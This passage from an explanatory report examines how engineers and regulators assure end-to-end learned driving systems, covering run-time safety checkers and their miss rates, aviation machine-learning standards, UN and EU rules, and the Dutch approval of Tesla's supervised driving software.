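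Much depends on how the layer chooses between systems. According to TechInformed (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said an evaluator returns control to the simpler system when he is "not very confident". This helps only if the evaluator detects those cases, and a network can give a wrong output with high confidence.

Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses both stacks. The car had the best overall result in the European safety ratings for 2025, but those ratings also cover crash protection and don't measure the arbitration layer separately. NVIDIA classes the system as Level 2++, so a person still has to supervise it. Several European companies plan robotaxis, vans or lorries on NVIDIA's platform, but none was in full commercial service in October 2026, according to Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For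 European Self-Driving Push*.

Mobileye divides the work among three systems. The primary system proposes a path, the guardian accepts or rejects it, and the fallback system supplies another path if the guardian rejects the first. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the same as a majority vote, because the fallback decides whenever the other two disagree. But three systems can easily give three different answers about where a lane runs, which leaves no majority. The guardian avoids this problem because it only accepts or rejects one proposal. As with voting, a bad outcome requires two errors, so the benefit depends on how often those errors occur together.

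### How much safer does a checker make the car?

The rate of dangerous events in a car with a checker is roughly

*u* · *m* + *f* · *h*

where *u* is how often the model proposes an unsafe action, *m* is the share of those that the checker misses, *f* is how often the checker intervenes without need, and *h* is the chance that such an intervention causes harm.

Suppose the model proposes an unsafe action once every 10⁴ hours and the checker misses 1 in 100 of these actions. The first term is then 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

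The checker's 1-in-100 miss rate has to be measured on the model's actual failures. A checker might miss 1% of obstacles on a test track but a much larger share of those that the model also misreads. If 10% of the model's failures have a cause that always defeats the checker too, such as low sun shining into a shared camera, and the checker misses 1% of the rest, its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or 10.9%. Dangerous events then occur about once in 92,000 hours.

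Measuring the checker's miss rate, *m*, on the road takes as long as testing the complete car. By the rule of three, showing that *m* is at most 1% requires about 300 unsafe proposals without a miss, and collecting them at one per 10⁴ hours takes 3 million hours. Showing directly that the complete car has at most one dangerous event in 10⁶ hours also takes 3 million hours. Simulation and staged tests can produce failures much faster, but the miss rate they give is correct for real roads only if those failures resemble the ones that happen there. After retraining, the model may fail in different situations, so the old miss rate may no longer apply.

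Unnecessary interventions can easily cause collisions more often than the checker misses dangers. A checker that examines ten proposals a second makes 360 million checks in 10⁴ hours. Even if it wrongly rejects only one in a million, it intervenes unnecessarily 360 times for every unsafe action the model proposes. If one in 1,000 of these sudden stops causes a rear-end collision, one happens about every 28,000 hours, 36 times the rate of missed dangers in the original example. Many of those collisions would be minor, but developers would still have a strong reason to make the checker less sensitive, which raises *m*.

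### Experiments with learned drivers

*Timed Rule-Based Supervision of an End-to-End Autonomous Parking Policy* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a programmed supervisor to a network that parks a car in the CARLA simulator. The network turns camera images and the position of the parking space into steering, throttle and brake commands. The supervisor cuts the throttle above 7.5 km/h, brakes when the car reaches its goal, and briefly applies the throttle if the car stalls. If the car is about to leave the car park, the supervisor brakes and then reverses for 2.5 seconds.

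The team made 384 attempts with the supervisor and 384 without it, using 16 parking spaces that were not in the training data. With the supervisor, successful attempts rose from 327 to 375, and collisions fell from 11 to 4. In one case, the network had lost track of its parking space, but the supervisor forced the car to reverse, which brought the space back into view, and the network then parked correctly. Results got slightly worse for two of the 16 spaces. Sometimes the network and the supervisor gave conflicting commands, and the car alternated between throttle and brake until time ran out.

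The same supervisor would probably do worse elsewhere. The team wrote its rules after watching the network fail in this car park, and the gains were concentrated in the spaces where those failures had occurred. The supervisor also received exact coordinates from the simulator, which a real car would have to estimate. Gao and colleagues state that their results prove neither safety nor success in other car parks.

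*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested a more general checker on TFv6, a strong end-to-end driving system. The checker has five rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering at high speed. Each rule limits the command, which for speed ranges from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle).

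For a red light, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop at the line. With braking of 4 m/s² and 18 m to go, this is √(2 × 4 × 18), or 12 m/s. The guard subtracts the car's speed and divides by a fixed number to get a limit. If the car travels at 15 m/s and the fixed number is 10 m/s, the limit is (12 − 15) / 10 = −0.3, so the car must use at least 30% of its braking. The guard then chooses the permitted command closest to the network's. If the network outputs 0.6, the guard changes it to −0.3 and leaves the steering the same.

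The team used the Fail2Drive benchmark, which has 100 pairs of short routes with the same hazard in a familiar and an unfamiliar form:

| Measure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success on familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Success on unfamiliar routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with a static object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
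| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes where the car drove too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard helped mainly where the network was weak. In one unfamiliar scene, the network treated a painted wall as open road and accelerated towards it, but radar detected something solid and the guard intervened. The guard also caused delays, which raised timeouts by 5 to 8 percentage points, and on the more familiar Bench2Drive routes the success rate fell from 99.0% to 94.8%.

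The figures without the guard come from a public leaderboard, while the team ran the guarded version itself, so variation between runs may explain part of the difference. The one-point drop on familiar routes means very little, but the gain of more than ten points on unfamiliar routes is probably real.

Both experiments allow a rough estimate of *m*. In the parking study, 4 of 11 collisions remained, or 36%. In the study by Patiño Idarraga's team, 48% of collisions with pedestrians, 51% with static objects and 70% with vehicles remained. These are not exact miss rates, because some of the remaining collisions may be new or may have been unavoidable, but they are far above 1 in 100. With a miss rate of 50%, the car in the earlier calculation would have a dangerous event once every 20,000 hours. In Li and colleagues' tests of four autopilots, InterFuser also drove through red lights despite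 its programmed safety module.

### What does the checker need to see?

The RSS formula needs distances and speeds, so a checker has to perceive the road. The guard in the Fail2Drive experiment used the network's own object detections and planned path, with radar as a partly separate source. It looked for obstacles only near the planned path, and it narrowed the search area when the network seemed to be steering around something. These choices reduced unnecessary braking but made the guard depend on the network it was checking.

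A checker with its own sensors depends less on the network, and its perception can be simpler. To prevent a collision, it has to detect that something solid is in the way, but it may not need to identify it. Engineers can specify this fairly well without defining a pedestrian, for example as "report any solid object wider than 30 cm in the car's path within 35 m", and test it with measured objects. NVIDIA includes separate perception in the rule-based safety functions it offers alongside end-to-end models.

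Simple perception is enough only for simple rules. To check who has right of way, a checker has to interpret lanes, signs and traffic lights, and each addition makes it more like the system it is supposed to check.

### When no safe fallback exists

Simplex also needs a baseline controller that works in every state the decision module allows. Braking is a reasonable fallback for a car following another, but a poor one for a car that is in the oncoming lane to overtake a lorry. The decision module would have to forbid overtaking unless it predicted that the car could safely finish or return to its lane. A checker that examines only the next command may find the problem too late.

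This happened in one Fail2Drive test. TFv6 planned a path into the oncoming lane, no permitted command was left, and the guard stopped the car. The simulator recorded a timeout instead of a collision, but on a real road a stationary car in the oncoming lane would still be in danger. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues note that their guard "cannot invent a safe trajectory the planner never proposed".

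*AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a recovery planner. A rule-based verifier checks the end-to-end model's proposals, and if it rejects them all, an AI agent generates new paths and revises them. This provides more options than braking, but the agent is much harder to verify than a simple baseline controller. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) also drops the requirement that engineers verify the baseline controller in advance, and relies on checks during operation instead.

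### Harms that distances and speeds don't show

Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A car could drive past without breaking any rule about distance or speed, yet it should turn around or take another route. Waymo uses a vision-language model to recognise such situations. It also mentions police officers directing traffic by hand, where the right action depends on what a gesture means.

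Engineers could easily write a rule to stay 50 m away from burning vehicles. But the checker would have to recognise fire, and engineers would need similar rules for fallen power lines, floods and every other hazard they could think of. Recognising all of these would probably require another learned model, which may be one reason Waymo's validation layer is AI-based.

Other checkers look for signs that a model is unreliable instead of checking its path against physical rules. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists several, including detectors for inputs unlike the training data and monitors that examine a model's internal activity. Its own method checks whether a driving model's path matches the model's written description of the manoeuvre. Such methods might detect problems that no distance rule covers, but they can't prove that an action is safe. For example, a path may match its description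 when both are wrong.

### What remains modular

A programmed checker is a unit in the full sense. It has a specification, and engineers can run it alone, measure its structural coverage, prove properties of its logic and give it a contract. The contract for an RSS checker assumes that the checker's measurements are accurate to within a stated margin, that the brakes work and that the car ahead brakes no harder than *B*. It guarantees that the car won't hit the car ahead. Because the contract assumes nothing about the learned model, developers can retrain the model without repeating the checker's unit tests or proofs.

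A separate checker can be verified as a module, and the safety argument can rest on it for the hazards its rules and sensors cover. For those hazards, engineers no longer have to show that the learned model never proposes a dangerous action. They still have to test the complete car after every update to measure how often the checker fails to stop a dangerous action, how often it intervenes unnecessarily, and whether the car can still complete its journeys. For other hazards, the safety argument still depends on the model, which is no easier to verify in layers than before.

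The gain is smaller if the checker is also a learned model. A learned checker has a narrower job than a driving system because it only judges paths that another system proposes, and developers can test it on large collections of good and bad paths. But it has no complete specification either, and retraining it can introduce new errors.

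## What evidence do standards and regulators accept?

A developer who has run simulations, counted road miles and added a checker still has to convince an authority that the system is safe enough to use. Aviation bodies are keeping their hierarchy of requirements and tests and adding a level for the learned part. Road regulators rely more on evidence about the whole vehicle, including evidence collected after approval.

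### A new level in the aircraft hierarchy

Engineers divide an aircraft into functions, systems and items. An item is a piece of software or hardware with its own requirements. Engineers following DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, trace an item's code back to those requirements. Nobody can trace the weights of a neural network back to requirements in this way. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are therefore writing joint guidance for learned software, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324.

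SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the standard's seventh draft, defines the draft's central idea, the machine learning constituent, as a bounded set of one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers treat this set as a single entity for assurance. A constituent can contain several items or form part of one. Its requirements come from the system above it, and the existing standards still apply to everything outside it.

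If the braking car were an aircraft system, the detector network and the code that prepares its camera images would form a constituent that must report any obstacle by the time it is 35 m away. The decision software would remain an ordinary item under DO-178C. But if one network did everything from camera to brake command, the constituent would cover almost the whole system. It would have the same requirement as the system, to stop the car within 35 m, so adding the constituent level would not divide the problem.

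### What takes the place of the old evidence?

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, uses a process called "learning assurance" for the learned part of a system. Developers have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the learned part meets its requirements and copes with new or slightly altered inputs. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this process adds a second V to the V-model, turning it into a W. The upper V covers the design and verification of the system, and the lower V covers data management and the training and validation of the model.

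The new evidence corresponds roughly to four kinds of evidence that engineers collect for conventional software:

| Conventional software | Problem with a network | EASA's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements refined down to code | Much of the behaviour comes from the data | Requirements for the data, such as completeness and correct labels |
| Links from code to requirements | Individual weights have no readable meaning | Records linking each version of the model to its data and training |
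| Structural coverage | A single test can reach 100% | Tests on independent data and a limit on the error for new inputs |
| Tests on the aircraft's computer | Training takes place on different hardware and software | Evidence that the transfer does not make the model worse |

The counterparts do somewhat different jobs. Training records can help an investigator trace a bad version to a batch of wrong labels, but they don't explain why the network produced a particular output. Structural coverage can reveal a function that nobody asked for, which tests on independent data would reveal only by luck.

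The limit on the error for new inputs is called a generalisation bound. A simple version, Hoeffding's inequality, applies when developers test a finished model on *n* independent examples. With 95% confidence,

error on new inputs ≤ error in the test + √(ln 20 / (2*n*))

For 10,000 images, the last term is about 1.2 percentage points, so a detector that missed 1% of obstacles in the test could miss up to 2.2% in use. Reducing the term to 0.01 points would take about 150 million images. Tighter formulas exist for rare errors, but they too assume new images come from the same mix of conditions as the test images.

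This may be why aviation is starting with less critical functions. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. The first issue of ARP6983 covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. EASA also rules out levels A and B for now. At level C, DO-178C requires statement coverage but not MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure, so nobody has yet had to find a replacement for MC/DC. An end-to-end model that flew a passenger aircraft would almost certainly need level A, so it would fall outside the guidance.

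The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is working from individual cases instead. Its first example, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, is a small network from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. The network recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a calculation that needed much more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the function is only level D. The network also avoids the oracle problem, since testers can presumably compare its answers with those of the original calculation.

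Neither of the European documents is final. The SAE and EUROCAE committee had aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. EASA published its proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. AIN (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, and EASA (2026) still described the first as a proposal in September. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft update to its technical guidance that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present, and took comments on it until 12 August.

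### Four standards for cars

Car makers work with several standards, each dealing with a different source of danger. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes the three ISO standards in the table below. The fourth, UL 4600, is a US standard for autonomous products. It covers the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

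| Standard | Main concern | Example in the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Something malfunctions | A computer fault erases the brake command |
| ISO 21448 | Everything works as designed, but the design is inadequate | Low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Developers mismanage the learned part | The training data show hardly any pedestrians at dusk |
| UL 4600 | The safety argument has gaps | Nobody has asked whether the car works at dusk |

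An end-to-end car has brakes, wiring and computers, so ISO 26262 still applies to much of it. For the network itself, the boundaries between the standards are less clear. If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian at dusk, the cause might be the camera, the training data or both, and there is no separate detector to examine. ISO/PAS 8800 asks developers to define the boundaries and interfaces of each AI component, but in a monolithic model the only interfaces are the sensor inputs and the final commands.

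The newer standards therefore fill gaps around ISO 26262 but don't restore the unit level that Salay and colleagues found missing in 2017. Chen and colleagues also warn that developers can't easily justify the safety of end-to-end systems by compliance alone, because the technology lacks validated standards.

### The UN rules on driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves without supervision. There are two parallel texts, because authorities in some countries approve vehicles before sale, while manufacturers in others, such as the United States, certify their own. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describe the main duties of manufacturers:

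- They run a safety management system, which is a set of company procedures covering the driving system from design to retirement. Auditors check it.
- They write a safety case showing that the system can handle the entire driving task without unreasonable risk.
- They test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that their simulators are credible.
- They monitor the vehicles in service and report on their performance. Each vehicle has to record safety-relevant data.

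The system has to drive at least as well as a competent human. A co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

Software without separate units can meet all of these duties. However, the maker of an end-to-end car needs more evidence about the whole vehicle to support safety-case claims that the maker of a modular car can support partly with unit tests and contracts. The requirement for credible simulators matters especially for end-to-end cars, because a simulator can suit one network much better than another.

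Flexible rules can also be harder to apply consistently. Two competent assessors may disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, whereas a fixed test gives every manufacturer the same target. A fixed test is easier to game, though, because developers can train a model to pass it.

Rules for whole vehicles also face the problem of specification. In May 2026, experts discussed whether the definition of a road user should include animals, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They left the question for a later meeting, though the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists.

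### Does testing ever end?

The EU has had its own approval rules for automated driving, Regulation 2022/1426, since 2022. Eriksson's *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026) identifies three ways the regulation handles systems whose behaviour nobody can fully inspect. The rules restrict each system to an operational design domain, use scenarios to test its overall behaviour instead of its components' mechanisms, and extend testing to public roads and the period after approval. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty and that the public become subjects in a continuing experiment.

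Calling this an experiment seems fair, but making cars modular would not end it. By the rule of three, no manufacturer can demonstrate a very low death rate before selling its cars, and modular arguments miss failures that appear only in the complete car. Regulators have more influence over how many people a hidden fault can harm before someone notices it.

Suppose an update introduces a fault that injures one person every 10 million km, each car drives 40 km a day, and the manufacturer needs 30 days to withdraw the update after identifying the fault. In those 30 days, a fleet of 1,000 cars would drive 1.2 million km and cause 0.12 further injuries on average, while a fleet of 100,000 cars would cause 12. The larger fleet would also reveal the fault sooner, but releasing updates to a small fleet first limits the harm.

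### Dividing the argument instead of the software

A safety case for an end-to-end learned model can still be divided into parts. Its writers usually start with a claim, such as "the car is safe enough on these roads", and break it into narrower claims until they can support each one directly with evidence. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, also requires them to look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or the evidence insufficient. They must answer each defeater or openly accept the remaining risk.

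Chen and colleagues applied this method to end-to-end driving. Most of the team works at the University of Warwick and one member at Wayve, which develops such systems. They divide the argument three times:

1. By phase: writing requirements, verification and validation, and the period after release.
2. By the steps of development within each phase.
3. By six factors within each step: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. Manufacturers originally used this list to find the causes of quality problems.

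For tests of an end-to-end braking model, the six factors might lead to the following claims:

| Factor | Claim | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Reviewers agree on what counts as a near miss | Two reviewers judge the same video differently |
| Machine | The simulated car brakes like the real one | Engineers compared them only on dry roads |
| Method | The test scenarios are new to the model | Some of them also appear in the training data |
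| Material | The test data include every listed type of obstacle | All the wheelchair users appear in daylight |
| Measurement | Distances are accurate to within 10 cm | Errors are larger in rain |
| Environment | The tests cover the whole operational design domain | No test took place in low sun |

Engineers can investigate each of these claims separately, and none of the claims refers to a part of the network. After retraining the model, engineers can keep some of the evidence. For example, the comparison of real and simulated braking remains valid if the car hasn't changed, but they have to repeat every test of the model's driving.

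However, these claims don't together imply that the car will stop safely, whereas the contracts in the modular braking car do. All six could be true of a model that fails to brake for a cyclist. They show that the tests are trustworthy, but the evidence that the car brakes has to come from the test results.

The list of factors can't guarantee a complete argument either, although completeness is one of the team's aims. It prompts engineers to ask about the environment, but they still have to think of specific conditions such as low sun. Chen and colleagues mention another weakness, that developers sometimes write a safety case to document decisions they have already made. Defeaters should help with this.

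### What the Dutch authority examined

Tesla's driving system has become the main European test of how regulators treat an end-to-end network. Tesla sold it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving. Because a driver has to supervise it, the new UN rules for driverless vehicles don't apply. It comes under UN Regulation 171, an older regulation on driver assistance, which it doesn't fully meet. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026 under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology that is at least as safe.

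RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of work. RDW staff carried out over 1,000 test runs of their own and spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. They used data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe, checked how Tesla had collected its data, and reviewed its statistics. Tesla must report to RDW monthly instead of yearly. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements.

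RDW's account describes tests of complete cars but doesn't mention any tests of parts of the network. RDW also says that commercial confidentiality limits what it can publish, so outsiders can't judge the evidence in detail.

By the time RDW gave this explanation in June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That is about 15 million miles, nearly four times the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated was needed to show an injury rate no higher than the US average. The result would be encouraging if RDW counted every injury crash as relevant, but the explanation doesn't define the term. The distance is too short to show much about deaths, since only about 0.16 would be expected at the US rate.

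### Tesla's case and the objections

Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of studies for regulators, attributes part of the conflict with the rules to the car's neural network, saying that it plans a path by continuous probabilistic optimization and that this is incompatible with deterministic regulations. But the five exemptions Tesla requested concern the car's behaviour. They would allow the car, for instance, to start manoeuvres without asking the driver to hold the wheel, to corner harder than the rules permit, and to exceed the speed limit to match traffic. A hand-programmed car that did these things would need the same exemptions.

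Tesla reports 40–69% fewer major collisions with the system than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. It acknowledges that the comparison doesn't account for weather, time of day or traffic density, so the rates may be lower because drivers use the system in easier conditions. The figures also come from North America. RDW has stressed that the American and European versions are not comparable, so the American figures are weak evidence for the European version.

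In Europe, Tesla's own engineers supervised 793,000 miles of driving without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system. By the rule of three, this shows only that such collisions happen less than 3.8 times per million miles, and that limit is about twice the US rate of reported crashes. Tesla also ran more than 230,000 tests at junctions, crossings and similar places in six cities, and the system passed over 99% of them with no safety-critical events. At roundabouts it passed 98.9% of 6,974 tests, which implies about 77 failures.

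Seven traffic-safety researchers examined Tesla's study for a Reuters investigation, which Claims Journal carried as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). They found the European mileage too small to compare crash rates. Tesla had used substitutes such as hard braking, honking and indicator use, some of which are poor signs of danger. The researchers also saw no evidence in the study that the system prevents fatal crashes. Reuters reported that Tesla had repeatedly tried to make the Dutch review less intense. RDW said that contact with manufacturers is routine and its assessments are independent. Tesla didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions.

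The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, raised broader objections. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it asked RDW to publish its evidence and explain whether it had tested the system at night and in other countries. In a June letter, ETSC (2026) urged transport ministers to wait for independent evidence. It cited US investigations into cars that ran red lights or failed to warn drivers about impaired cameras, and the risk that drivers rely too much on a capable system.

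The driver acts as the run-time checker in this design, but becomes a worse one as the model improves, because drivers come to rely on it too much. Suppose the system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 km and the driver fails to correct 1 in 100 of them. One mistake then goes uncorrected every 100,000 km. If an update reduces the mistakes to one every 10,000 km, but drivers now pay less attention and miss 1 in 10, one mistake still goes uncorrected every 100,000 km.

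Tesla addresses this concern in its submission, though not as a direct reply to ETSC. It reports that drivers using the system on motorways showed 67% fewer signs of fatigue than those driving manually, and that only 2.5% of lane changes in North America followed a recent warning to the driver. It also argues that regulators should judge the car's manoeuvres together with driver monitoring and driver education. This is reasonable for a supervised system, but a low collision rate then doesn't show how well the network would drive alone. The attention figures come from Tesla's own monitoring system, so their accuracy depends on how well that system detects distracted drivers.

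In its letter, ETSC also says that Europe has no independent body to investigate crashes involving these systems. ETSC (2026) argues that authorities should treat such crashes more like aviation incidents, because a software failure affects every car with the same software. This argument is especially strong when the car uses an end-to-end model, because investigators can't isolate a faulty unit and clear the rest of the system.

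### The EU vote

Tesla has since made several changes under pressure from France, Germany and other countries. The system can now exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, reports that this allowance resets to zero every time the car starts, that drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and that attention warnings come earlier. Regulators could demand all of these changes without knowing how the network works.

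EU countries may vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to approve Tesla's driver-assistance software for the whole EU. Approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). Germany's transport minister backed approval in October (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*, 2026).

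The outcome is still undecided. Jakobi reports that, according to the European Commission, everyone involved thinks further technical changes are needed before EU-wide approval. Twelve countries have recognised the Dutch decision so far. If the proposal fails, their national approvals will expire after six months.
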